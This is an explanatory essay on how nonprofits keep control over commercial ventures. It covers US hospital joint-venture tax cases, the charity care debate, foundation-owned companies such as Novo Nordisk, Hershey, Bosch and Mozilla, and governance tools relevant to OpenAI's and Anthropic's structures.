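Redlands Surgical Services was a nonprofit subsidiary of a California hospital system. Its only activity was its stake in partnerships that ran an outpatient surgery centre near the hospital. The other general partner was a subsidiary of Surgical Care Affiliates, a for-profit company. The IRS refused to grant Redlands a tax exemption, and the Tax Court upheld the refusal in 1999.

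The two sides had equal votes, so Redlands could block a proposal but could not pass one alone. An affiliate of the for-profit partner managed the centre under a contract that ran for at least 15 years and paid 6 percent of gross revenue, which gave the affiliate a reason to bring in paying patients. Disagreements between the partners went to arbitration, and the arbitrators did not have to give the charitable purpose priority. The court concluded that Redlands had given up effective control to private parties. It also noted that the centre gave no free care to poor patients and treated very few on Medi-Cal, California's programme for people on low incomes. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 2001.

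St. David's, a Texas hospital charity, put all its hospitals into a partnership with Columbia/HCA in 1996. The IRS later revoked its tax exemption, and St. David's paid the tax and sued for a refund. St. David's had stronger protections than Redlands. The partnership agreement required the manager to run the hospitals for the community's benefit. St. David's could remove the chief executive without its partner's consent, and it could dissolve the partnership if its lawyers advised that its exemption was at risk. A district judge thought these protections were clearly sufficient and ruled for St. David's without a trial.

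In 2003 the Fifth Circuit sent the case back for a jury to decide. Its presumption in favour of a nonprofit that keeps control had a counterpart: it presumed the opposite of one that cedes control to a for-profit partner. And it doubted whether St. David's powers would work in practice:

- St. David's could veto proposals on the partnership's board, but it could not start anything without its partner's support.
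- The government argued that the chief executive had failed to deliver required reports on charity care and that St. David's had done nothing about it. If so, the power to dismiss the chief executive might exist only on paper.
- If St. David's dissolved the partnership, a non-compete clause would stop both sides from running hospitals in the area for a time. Columbia/HCA had hospitals across the country, while St. David's worked only around Austin, so the threat to dissolve would hurt St. David's more.

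St. David's kept its tax exemption after a jury found in its favor in 2004. The verdict settled only the facts of one partnership, and juries don't give reasons, so it set no rule for how much control a charity must keep. The appeals court's opinion has mattered more, because lawyers who draft these agreements now have to ask whether the charity could realistically use each power they give it.

### When the venture is a side activity

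The IRS was much more lenient in Revenue Ruling 2004-51, which concerned the university's teacher-training venture. The university held half the shares and half the board seats, no more than the second hospital, but it alone controlled the teaching. The video business had the final say on where to provide video links and on staff such as camera operators. According to Aprill and colleagues, the governing documents also required all contracts to be at arm's length and at fair market value. The IRS concluded that the university would keep its tax exemption and would not owe unrelated business tax on its share of the income.

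| | What the charity put in | Charity's ownership | Board seats, charity to partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling 98-15, first hospital | Its whole hospital | In proportion to its contribution | 3 to 2 | Keeps exemption |
| Ruling 98-15, second hospital | Its whole hospital | In proportion to its contribution | 3 to 3 | Loses exemption |
| Redlands | A surgery centre stake, its only activity | 46 percent | 2 to 2 | Denied exemption |
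| St. David's | All its hospitals | 45.9 percent | Equal | Jury finds for the charity |
| Ruling 2004-51 | A small part of a university's work | 50 percent | 3 to 3 | Keeps exemption |

The charities lacked a majority on four of these five boards, yet the results differed, so neither board seats nor ownership can explain them. The results depended mostly on whether the charity had the final say over the decisions that made the activity charitable, such as what a course taught or which patients a hospital served, and on how much of the charity was at stake.

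The IRS judges a charity on everything it does, so it matters how much of its work the charity puts into a joint venture. Suppose a university with a $2 billion budget owns half of a training company that makes a $4 million profit. If the university lost all influence over the training and the work stopped serving its educational purpose, its $2 million share would become unrelated income and it would owe $420,000 in tax. It would keep its exemption because it would still be teaching tens of thousands of students. But a hospital charity that has put its only hospital into a partnership has no other charitable activity, so it loses its exemption if the partner takes control of the hospital.

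A university that falls out with its video partner can leave and carry on, but a nonprofit that leaves the partnership running its hospital may have no hospital to go back to. Its partner knows this, so the nonprofit is in a weaker position to threaten to leave and needs stronger rights written into the agreement at the start.

Redlands shows that whether something is a side activity depends on which organisation's activities are counted, and lawyers can change that by moving a stake from one entity to another. One surgery centre was a side activity for the hospital system as a whole, but the system had put its stake in a separate nonprofit that did nothing else. The court judged that nonprofit by itself and refused to treat it as part of the hospital. If the hospital had held the stake directly, the most likely consequence would have been tax on the income.

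Hetzner (2024, *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems*) traced OpenAI's 2019 structure mainly to the 1998 change in hospital law. Aprill and colleagues found that OpenAI's partnership agreement had terms similar to those in the 2004 ruling, even though the ruling did not bind it. The 2004 ruling is the more lenient precedent, but OpenAI's nonprofit is more like the hospitals that put everything into a joint venture, because its researchers and technology are in the company.

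The hospital rulings don't apply directly to OpenAI's present company, because it is a corporation, not a partnership. That makes the Foundation's tax exemption safer but not the mission, since a hospital run for its investors would neglect the same patients under either legal form.

### Charity care and the tax exemption

If running a large business pulls charities away from their mission, the effect should be easiest to see in hospitals. US law has never set a minimum amount of free care. Before 1969 the IRS expected a charitable hospital to treat people who could not pay, as far as it could afford to. A ruling that year replaced this with a looser test of benefit to the community, which a hospital could meet, for example, by having an emergency room open to everyone and a board drawn from the community. Since the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a nonprofit hospital has also needed a written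 policy on financial assistance, but it can largely decide how generous to be.

Ge Bai and colleagues compared 4,663 hospitals in a 2021 *Health Affairs* paper, using the cost reports that hospitals file with Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In 2018 nonprofit hospitals spent $2.30 of every $100 in expenses on charity care, compared with $3.80 at for-profit hospitals and $4.10 at government hospitals. These figures are averages, however, and for-profit chains have many hospitals in southern states that did not expand Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Hospitals in those states see more uninsured patients.

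*Comparing the Value of Nonprofit Hospitals' Tax Exemption to Their Community Benefits* (2018), by Bradley Herring and colleagues, used tax returns and cost reports from 2012. It estimated that the exemption was worth 5.9 percent of the average nonprofit hospital's expenses and that its community benefits were worth 7.6 percent. Because for-profit hospitals provide some of the same benefits while paying tax, the researchers also estimated how much more the nonprofits provided than a for-profit would have. These extra benefits came to 5.7 percent of expenses, including 1.7 percent for extra charity care. They were worth more than the exemption at 62 percent of the nonprofit hospitals.

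Hetzner mentions a much harsher finding, that three out of four nonprofits spent less on charity care than they received in tax exemptions. That matches a 2023 analysis by the Lown Institute, a health policy think tank, which put the figure at 77 percent of 1,773 hospital organisations. Lown counted financial assistance and some spending on community health, but not research, the training of doctors, or losses on Medicaid patients. Hetzner presents the finding as part of a controversy over joint ventures with for-profit companies, but Lown did not compare hospitals with and without such partners.

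The American Hospital Association objects to those omissions. It commissioned an analysis from the accounting firm EY, which estimated that nonprofit hospitals provided $129 billion in benefits in 2020, almost ten times the $13 billion in federal revenue lost to their tax exemption. EY's benefit total includes bad debts and losses on Medicare patients, and its cost figure leaves out state and local taxes. KFF, a health research organisation, estimated that the full exemption was worth $28 billion that year, with state and local taxes making up about half. It put nonprofit hospitals' charity care at $16 billion.

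Ascension's own figures give very different totals for community benefit depending on what is counted. Its charity care cost $570 million in fiscal 2025, or 2.3 percent of revenue. Fierce Healthcare's *Ascension credits discipline for $133M operating improvement in Q1* reported $1.7 billion for discounted care and other community benefits, or 6.7 percent of revenue. Including the $1.8 billion Ascension lost on Medicare patients raises the total to almost 14 percent. UPMC's charity care cost $183 million in 2025, or 1.4 percent of its patient revenue, and it also gave the University of Pittsburgh $260 million for teaching and research.

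The hospitals have a fair case for counting Medicaid losses, training and research, which serve purposes most people would call charitable. Their case for counting Medicare losses is weaker, since for-profit hospitals treat Medicare patients at the same government rates and this isn't considered charity. Under the narrower definitions, a large minority of nonprofit hospitals, and perhaps a majority, give back less than they receive.

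A fall in charity care from one year to the next is also hard to interpret. Ascension's *Consolidated Interim Financial Statements and Supplementary Information* (2026) puts the cost of its charity care at $356 million for the nine months to March 2026, down from $408 million a year earlier. Ascension gave up hospitals in between, so the total could have fallen even if the hospitals it kept provided as much charity care as before.

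### Whether business changes how hospitals behave

None of those studies shows that commercial activity caused the shortfall. Researchers would need a case where hospitals' finances or competition changed and they could observe how the hospitals responded.

In 1990, California began paying hospitals extra if they treated a large enough share of poor patients. In a 2000 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Mark Duggan showed that nonprofit hospitals sought these newly profitable patients about as actively as for-profit hospitals did, drawing them away from public hospitals. The nonprofits mostly added the extra money to their financial assets. Duggan concluded that they were no more altruistic than the for-profits, although his evidence covers only their response to one payment scheme.

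Competition also seems to change what nonprofit hospitals do, even when their ownership stays the same. In a 2009 paper, Austin Nichols and Jill Horwitz, one of the three scholars who analysed OpenAI's structure, found that nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit hospitals around them were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. The nonprofits may have been imitating the for-profits, or the for-profits may have left them with less money for unprofitable services.

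There is also evidence on the other side. David Dranove, Craig Garthwaite and Christopher Ody studied how nonprofit hospitals responded when the 2008 stock market crash shrank their investments. The average hospital did not raise prices to make up the loss, which is consistent with it already charging as much as it could. Instead, it cut back on unprofitable services. That implies that investment income had been paying for care the hospital would otherwise have dropped, which is what a charity's money-making arm is supposed to do. It also means that patients can lose those services when the stock market falls.

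The most drastic change a nonprofit hospital can make is to become a for-profit one. Karen Joynt and colleagues, in a 2014 paper in *JAMA*, compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved. Their death rates did not change relative to the others, and neither did the proportion of their patients who were poor or from minorities. For-profit owners may look after patients better than their critics expect, or many of these nonprofits may already have been behaving like businesses, so that conversion changed little. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also did not measure free care, training or research, which a hospital has the most room to cut without raising its death rate.

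## Foundations that own companies larger than themselves

Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, and the companies they control make up 70 percent of the value of its stock market, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). Typically, a founder who wanted his company to outlive him gave his shares to a foundation near the end of his career. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The foundation's directors usually choose their own successors and earn a fixed fee. The regulator checks only that they obey the law and the foundation's charter.

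Danish law doesn't require these foundations to give anything to charity. Most of their charters provide for it, but often only after the company's needs are met. The Hempel Foundation's charter, for example, requires it first to secure the future of the Hempel companies and then to support good causes out of the profits. An American charity could not rank its purposes that way. Even so, Hansmann and Thomsen think these foundations and their companies closely resemble American hospital groups with a nonprofit parent.

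### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, earned DKK 102 billion (about $15.5 billion) in 2025. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls it through a wholly owned holding company, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* reports that the holding company has 77.3 percent of the votes in Novo Nordisk but 28.1 percent of the shares, not much more than the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

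The difference comes from Novo Nordisk's two classes of share. According to the company's *Ownership and share model*, each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share, and Novo Holdings has all the A shares. They make up about 24 percent of the capital. For every 100 shares, then, the 24 A shares carry 240 votes and the 76 B shares carry 76, which gives the A shares about 76 percent of the votes. Novo Holdings gets the rest of its votes from B shares, which trade on the stock exchange. The Foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares.

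The Foundation's board elects the board of Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings has a majority of the votes at Novo Nordisk's general meeting, so it can fill every board seat except the four that employees elect.

Novo Holdings also controls Novonesis, an enzyme maker, and has other investments worth hundreds of billions of kroner. Those other investments have produced about half its results over the past ten years, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. In 2025 Novo Holdings paid the Foundation a DKK 6 billion dividend. The Foundation committed DKK 11.8 billion (about $1.8 billion) to grants and philanthropic investments that year, mostly for research, hospitals, nature and humanitarian work. It may also hold money back so that it can keep control by buying more shares if its companies need capital, which can leave less for philanthropy.

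In 2025 the Foundation used its votes to replace most of the company's board. Novo Nordisk's share of the world diabetes market fell from 33.7 to 30.1 percent over the year. In May the company's board announced that it would replace the chief executive, with the Foundation's support, and the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the board as an observer. By October the two boards disagreed about how much the company's board should change. According to Novo Nordisk (2025), the company's directors wanted to add a few people with new skills, while the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration".

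The directors knew the Foundation had the votes, and they called a shareholders' meeting. The chair, the vice chair and five others left. Only the employees' representatives and Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, stayed. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement.

Sørensen was Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016 and still chairs the Foundation. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, which went to another member of the Foundation's board. The Foundation acknowledges in its annual report that his two roles conflict with the group's governance principles, and it intends him to stay for two to three years at most. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* quotes him telling investors that this was not the "governance that we want for the future". But the Foundation's board had drawn up the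 principles, and no outsider could enforce them.

The Foundation clearly controls the company. But it used that control to restore the company's growth, as any large shareholder might have wanted, and didn't have to choose between profits and patients.

### Hershey

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and his wife Catherine founded a boarding school for orphans in 1909. In 1918 he gave its trust nearly all his shares in the company. The school now houses and teaches about 2,000 children from low-income families, free of charge. It counts as a public charity, so the limit on private foundations' business holdings does not apply to it.

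Hershey's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 148.1 million common shares, with one vote each, and 54.6 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. A shareholder proposal reproduced in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY* states that the school's trustee, the Hershey Trust Company, held nearly all the Class B shares in March 2024. If it still does, those shares make up 27 percent of the company's total and carry about 79 percent of the votes. The two classes vote together on most of Hershey's directors, so the trustee can elect those directors alone.

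The school's trust owns the trust company that manages it, so the company's directors in effect elect themselves. They also govern the school.

In 2002 these directors tried to sell the chocolate company. Hershey shares made up more than half of the trust's assets, and a bad decade for chocolate could have hurt the school. The trust deed didn't require the trustees to keep the shares. But the company was the main employer in Hershey, Pennsylvania, and when the plan became public in July, workers and residents protested. The state attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and it issued a preliminary injunction in early September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to turn down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company. An appeals court upheld the injunction, and the state legislature later required trustees to consider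 the local community before selling a company like Hershey.

An attorney general is supposed to protect a charity's beneficiaries, here the schoolchildren, not the town. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff argued in 2008 that Fisher had made the children worse off. After adjusting for the wider market, they found that Hershey's share price rose by more than 25 percent on news of the possible sale and fell by nearly 12 percent when the trustees abandoned it. They estimated the trust's loss at about $850 million and took this as evidence that the trust was an inefficient owner.

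Hansmann and Thomsen object that this is one event at one company. They add that Hershey outperformed its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the event, and cite evidence that it had done so over at least 35 years. This record is a good reply to the charge that the trust ran the company badly. But buyers also pay a premium for well-run companies, so the school could still have lost money by keeping Hershey.

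Wrigley's offer was worth about $44.50 a share, adjusted for a later stock split. Hershey's shares closed at $166.99 on 27 June 2025, about 3.75 times as much, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose about sevenfold. Neither figure includes dividends, and Hershey would have compared much better in 2023, when its shares peaked. Still, the trustees who wanted to diversify had a reasonable case.

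### Bosch

Robert Bosch GmbH, the German maker of car parts, power tools and household appliances, has sales of about €90 billion a year. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, holds 94 percent of its capital but does not vote. The Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that a separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, now holds the charity's votes.

The founder's descendants gave up their remaining stake of about 7.4 percent in 2020, most of it to a new nonprofit company. They kept 0.001 percent of the capital, which carries about 7 percent of the votes, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020). The Industrietreuhand holds the other 93 percent or so of the votes. Its partners are mostly current and former business executives, including some from Bosch. It chooses the shareholders' representatives on Bosch's supervisory board,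 where German law gives employees half the seats.

The charity spends its dividends on health, education and other causes. It owns a hospital campus in Stuttgart and several medical research institutes, and it part-owns an international school in Freiburg. These would all need other funding if Bosch stopped paying dividends, but the charity can't vote for a larger dividend. The Industrietreuhand's duty is to protect the company's long-term existence and financial independence. Its partners don't gain personally from keeping money in the company, but they have little reason to pay out more than they think it can spare.

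Bosch has had no public fight between its owners like the one at Novo Nordisk, but its charitable ownership faced a harder test in September 2025. The company announced 13,000 job cuts, mainly at its German car-parts plants, on top of about 9,000 it had already planned. Unions protested the cuts, on which the charity had no vote even though it owned nearly all of Bosch.

The people who set up Bosch's arrangement meant to separate the charity from control of the company. In 1972 Hans Merkle, who then ran the company, wrote that the separation let the charity work for the common good without calling the company's business practices into question. The separation also suits German tax law, which can treat a charity as running a business if it helps manage a company it owns. The charity doesn't have to make commercial decisions, but it also has no say in them, even when they hurt people.

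### Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation, a California public charity, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. The Foundation's board chooses the company's directors. Mozilla describes its companies as having a "double bottom line," meaning they should both make money for the Foundation and build products that reflect its vision of the internet.

The Mozilla Corporation sends the Mozilla Foundation relatively little money. In 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and its other companies, and $7.8 million in gifts and grants, according to Mozilla. It spent the money on research, fellowships and campaigns, especially about AI. But Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine, was paying the group almost $500 million a year, according to The Libre News' *Behind Mozilla's Finances*. Most of that money goes towards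 making Firefox.

The Mozilla Foundation set up the Mozilla Corporation in 2005, when search income was growing fast. The Foundation had already received some of that income directly and treated it as tax-free royalties. The IRS disagreed, and the Foundation settled for $1.5 million in 2012.

Mozilla's dependence on Google became a threat in August 2024, when a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive default agreements. The Justice Department wanted him to ban payments for default placement altogether. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of the company's revenue and that about 85 percent of that came from Google. He said that losing Google's payments could put Firefox out of business. Mozilla had made Yahoo Firefox's default search engine in the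 United States in 2014, but many users didn't like the change, and it returned to Google three years later.

In September 2025 Mehta decided that Google could keep paying browsers for default placement, partly because a ban could seriously harm companies like Mozilla. But Google can no longer make the agreements exclusive, and in December he limited them to one year. Mozilla therefore kept its main source of income but lost the security of a long contract. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

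The Mozilla Foundation has complete legal control of its company, but it can't make Google renew their contract. A nonprofit that sells no shares still needs income, and one large customer can limit its choices as much as an investor could. Mozilla campaigns for an open internet, yet most of its income comes from a company that a court found had illegally maintained a monopoly. Even so, Mozilla has spent two decades using that money to develop a browser that competes with Google's.

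### How foundation-owned companies perform

Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because the foundations' directors own no shares and earn no bonuses, and nobody can vote them out or buy the company against their will. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent three decades testing this prediction, often with Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale.

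*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. The closure rate was 1.5 percent for foundation-owned companies and 2.8 percent for the others. A company counted as closed if it stopped filing accounts and then became inactive, whether through bankruptcy or a merger. The foundation-owned companies also had less debt, with shareholders' money financing 52 percent of their assets on average, compared with 42 percent at the others.

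Foundation-owned companies have 817 employees on average, against 38 for other companies, and big companies close less often. Even after adjusting for size, foundation-owned companies closed less often than others. But there was no clear difference when they were compared only with family-owned companies, so a committed owner of either kind may be enough to make closure less likely.

If those closure rates stayed constant, a foundation-owned company would last nearly twice as long as other companies. In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen says that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies, but that figure describes the foundations rather than the companies they own. Danish law partly explains their long lives, because it doesn't allow a foundation to dissolve while its purpose is still valid, except in bankruptcy.

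On profit, earlier Danish studies found that foundation-owned companies earned about the same return on shareholders' money as other companies, and that their earnings varied less from year to year. The newest study is more favourable. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, used data on 296 listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020. Foundations controlled 97 of them, and the rest were companies of similar size in the same industries. The researchers used two main measures:

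- Return on assets, which is profit (here before interest, tax and depreciation) as a percentage of everything the company owns. It averaged 12.1 percent at foundation-owned companies and 10 percent at the others.
- Tobin's q, which is roughly the market value of a company divided by the book value of its assets. A higher figure means that investors expect more from those assets. It averaged 1.63 at foundation-owned companies and 1.32 at the others.

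When the researchers adjusted for factors such as debt, growth and age, the gap in return on assets grew from 2.1 to between 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points, and the gap in Tobin's q grew from 0.31 to just over 0.5. Foundation-owned companies also lost less value in the 2008 financial crisis and seem to have cut fewer jobs, though the evidence on jobs is weak. Companies owned by charitable foundations did at least as well as those owned by foundations that also pay the founder's family, which is some evidence that charitable owners need not be careless.

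### Selection effects

These comparisons can't show that a foundation makes a company more successful. Founders rarely set up a foundation to preserve a failing business, so foundation-owned companies probably started out better than average. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their study had kept their stakes for 44 years on average, and that an early advantage should have faded by then. That is plausible, but a company that had failed or been sold before 2001 would not be in the data. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive.

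Danish savings banks show that foundation ownership can go badly without a founder. In 1988 Denmark let savings associations become listed banks controlled by new foundations. These banks had no famous entrepreneur and, by Hansmann and Thomsen's account, a long record of mediocre results. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor oversight by the foundations' directors.

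Takeovers distort the comparison too. Foreign buyers often acquire profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the data. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in the statistics.

A high average return can also hide missed opportunities. Suppose capital costs 7 percent a year, and two companies can each invest DKK 100 million in a project that earns 15 percent and another DKK 100 million in one that earns 10 percent. A foundation-owned company that will not borrow or issue shares takes only the first project and earns DKK 8 million more than its capital costs. Its competitor takes both and earns DKK 11 million more than its capital costs, but its average return is only 12.5 percent. The foundation-owned company looks better by return on assets, although it has created less wealth.

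The foundations also have an interest in the results. Nine of them helped fund the 2018 study of long-term ownership, and the researchers disclosed this funding only in a correction the next year (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Corrigendum*). One of the nine, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, has also supported Thomsen's later work. Replication by researchers without such funding would help, though the funding is no reason to reject the findings.

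### Managerial distance

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked why some foundation-owned companies do better than others, which avoids the problem of comparing them with ordinary companies. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), they used the term "managerial distance" for how separate a foundation is from the company it owns. Distance is lowest when the same people sit on both boards and the foundation has no office of its own, and highest when the foundation has its own directors and staff and watches the company from outside. They suggested that distance leads a foundation's directors to judge the company as a real owner would, instead of defending decisions they had made themselves.

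The 2018 version of the study covers 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. It gives a foundation one point for each of these features:

- No more than two of its directors also sit on the company's board.
- The company has private outside shareholders.
- The company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
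- The foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose.

A company's outside shares count as either private or listed, not both, so the highest possible score is five. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 5 percent.

Returns were highest when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board. Returns were below average when the boards had no members in common, perhaps because a foundation board with no link to the company doesn't know enough about it. At most foundations, the overlap was far more than a quarter, and at 39 percent of the companies the two boards overlapped completely.

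Profitable companies may find it easier to list their shares or pay for a separate office. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 of the companies. These scores predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, but 1998 profits did not predict later profits and were negatively related to later scores. This makes it less likely that profit came first, though something else, such as a capable founder, could explain both the scores and the profits.

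The result disappeared when the researchers looked only at changes within each company over time. Foundations' scores hardly changed in those years, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence supports some separation between the boards but doesn't show exactly how to arrange it. Danish lawmakers were persuaded enough by the case for separation that in 2011 they dropped a rule requiring most directors of a bank's foundation to sit on the bank's board as well.

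Sørensen chairs the boards of both Novo Nordisk and the Foundation, which shows a weakness in Hansmann and Thomsen's measure. On that measure, one shared director is close to ideal, even if that director chairs both boards. But if the company does badly under Sørensen, the Foundation's board will have to judge its own chair's work.

### Whether the product is the mission

All these studies measure success by profit, survival or market value. Those measures suit a charity that only wants money from its company, but they are of little use for judging a company that also does the charity's work.

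| | Charity's share of capital | Charity's share of votes | Is the product the mission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | About 27 percent | About 79 percent | No |
| Bosch | 94 percent | None | No |
| Novo Nordisk | 28.1 percent | 77.3 percent | Partly |
| Mozilla | 100 percent | 100 percent | Largely |

Hershey funds a school much as a museum shop funds a museum, but on a far larger scale. The school's work doesn't depend on making chocolate, so the children would have gone on living and studying there if the trust had sold the company in 2002. Bosch's charity doesn't depend on making car parts either, so it can safely leave the votes to others as long as it receives dividends. Selling either company would mainly affect its workers and the towns where they live.

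Novo Nordisk is harder to classify. The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to improve human health, and the company makes diabetes treatments. But the Foundation's articles list supporting research and other good causes as its charitable objectives, with the company's stability as a separate aim. The Foundation could fund research just as well with dividends from a brewery, as the Carlsberg Foundation does.

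The two aims can conflict over prices. Suppose Novo Nordisk charged less for insulin, saving patients and insurers DKK 10 billion a year and cutting its profit by the same amount. The Foundation would bear DKK 2.8 billion of the loss, and other shareholders would bear the remaining DKK 7.2 billion. A foundation concerned only with health might well accept that. The other shareholders would object that they had invested in a business, and the Foundation itself describes its task as to be an engaged owner and earn attractive returns.

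Mozilla most resembles the museum that moved its collection into an operating company, though the Mozilla Foundation still runs programmes of its own. Firefox gives people a browser that no large technology company controls, and its user base gives Mozilla some influence over how the web works. If Mozilla sold Firefox for a good price, the Foundation could make far more grants but would lose most of that influence. If Firefox instead made record profits by tracking its users, it would do well on every measure in Thomsen's studies but would no longer serve the Foundation's purpose in owning it.

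## What it means for a nonprofit to control a company

Ownership gives a nonprofit a claim on a company's profits and sale value, but it is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Bosch's charity owns 94 percent of Bosch and has no vote on anything the company does. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board in under a month, although it owns only about 28 percent of the company.

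A nonprofit has the control its mission needs if it can make the company do what the mission requires and stop it from damaging the mission, even when managers and other shareholders object. How much power that takes depends on the mission. A charity that only wants dividends needs little more than honest accounts, but a shipbuilding museum that owns a conservation laboratory needs the final say over which hulls the laboratory treats.

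Oversight is weaker than control. When Lars Rebien Sørensen joined Novo Nordisk's board as an observer in May 2025, he could follow the discussion but not vote. Influence gives no legal rights, though it can matter more in practice. A large customer, a lender or a team of valued engineers may get what it wants because losing it would seriously harm the company.

### Votes, share classes and appointments

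Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on its largest changes, such as mergers and amendments to its charter. A nonprofit with more than half the votes can decide most of these votes alone. But under Delaware law, where most large American companies incorporate, the board, not the shareholders, runs the company. A majority nonprofit owner that dislikes a product has to replace the directors and wait for the new ones to withdraw it. Its majority also shrinks each time the company issues shares to someone else.

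A special share class can protect the nonprofit from that, as Novo Nordisk's A shares do. It can carry extra votes, or the sole right to choose some of the directors, without any right to profits. But these rights may lapse on a set date or when the holder sells, and other shareholders may be able to rewrite them unless the class has its own vote on changes. The shares also give power over only the company that issued them. If the managers moved the staff and technology to a sister company, the nonprofit could keep all its rights in the original company and still lose control of the business.

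In a partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, however small its stake. OpenAI's nonprofit used this form of control before 2025. As Aprill and colleagues describe, it also managed the second company in the structure through an agreement, so it did not need a majority of that company's shares.

The power to appoint and remove directors gives a nonprofit more influence than any single vote, because directors hire the chief executive, approve the budget and decide what the company sells. A nonprofit that can appoint directors but must wait three years for their terms to end can do little about a bad choice, so it needs the power to remove them too. Even then, it cannot simply give them orders, since they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a body. Directors may also adopt the managers' views, because managers prepare most of what they read. The people a board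 depends on can also defy it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### Vetoes, purposes and independent directors

A veto over listed decisions, typically mergers, new shares and changes to the charter, can protect a nonprofit that has few votes. But other decisions can have much the same effect as the listed ones. If the museum can veto any sale of its timber laboratory, the other owners might still license the laboratory's method permanently to a yacht builder for a lump sum. A veto also does not let the nonprofit initiate decisions, which was the appeals court's complaint about St. David's powers over its hospitals.

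A purpose clause in the charter lets directors put other goals ahead of the highest price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have weighed that concern against the money.

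The clause permits directors to refuse such an offer but seldom requires them to. Experts quoted in the same article thought that Anthropic, which is a PBC, had wide leeway in measuring its own benefit to society. In Delaware only shareholders, not people the company harms, can sue a PBC's directors for getting the balance wrong. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic said it added a trust to its structure partly because PBC directors are not accountable to the public. Shareholders can also drop the purpose altogether, and since 2020 Delaware has required only a simple majority of the votes to do so.

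An independent director has no job at the company and no financial interest in it, so can judge a deal that would enrich the managers. But the director may know too little about the business to object, or may owe the seat to the chief executive.

Directors can also be too hard to remove. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board. The board had authority over the brand's social mission, and its members largely chose their own successors. In 2021 the board backed an end to sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven American states then sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in protest, according to Fortune (2026). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the magazine that the arrangement was "ill-considered", because Unilever could not easily remove the directors however much they cost it. Fried and Reiter (2026) use the case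 as a comparison when they criticise OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance.

Ben & Jerry's board turned out to be weaker than Fried's account suggests, though Unilever's investors had reason to complain. Unilever could not easily dismiss the directors, but in 2022 it sold the disputed Israeli business to a local licensee, who went on selling the ice cream. In late 2025 the brand's new parent company introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair.

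### Licences, information and regulators' conditions

A nonprofit can keep a brand or a patent and license it to the company on conditions. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has considerable power over some of the largest American health insurers because an insurer that breaks its rules could lose the right to use one of the industry's best-known names. A licence gives the nonprofit less power as the company develops its own brand or technology. Threatening to end the licence is also a weak threat if the nonprofit depends on the royalties, because ending it would hurt the nonprofit too.

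None of these powers is much use if the nonprofit does not know what the company is doing. It can ask for the right to inspect records, attend meetings or receive notice before certain decisions. A report that arrives after a product has gone on sale may help the nonprofit discipline the managers, but not prevent the harm. Managers can also hide a problem in thousands of pages that part-time directors have no time to read. Aprill and colleagues warn that even the most careful structure fails if directors do not carry out their duties, and directors need information to do so. A nonprofit with its own expert staff is in a better position, although it may depend on the company for the money to pay them.

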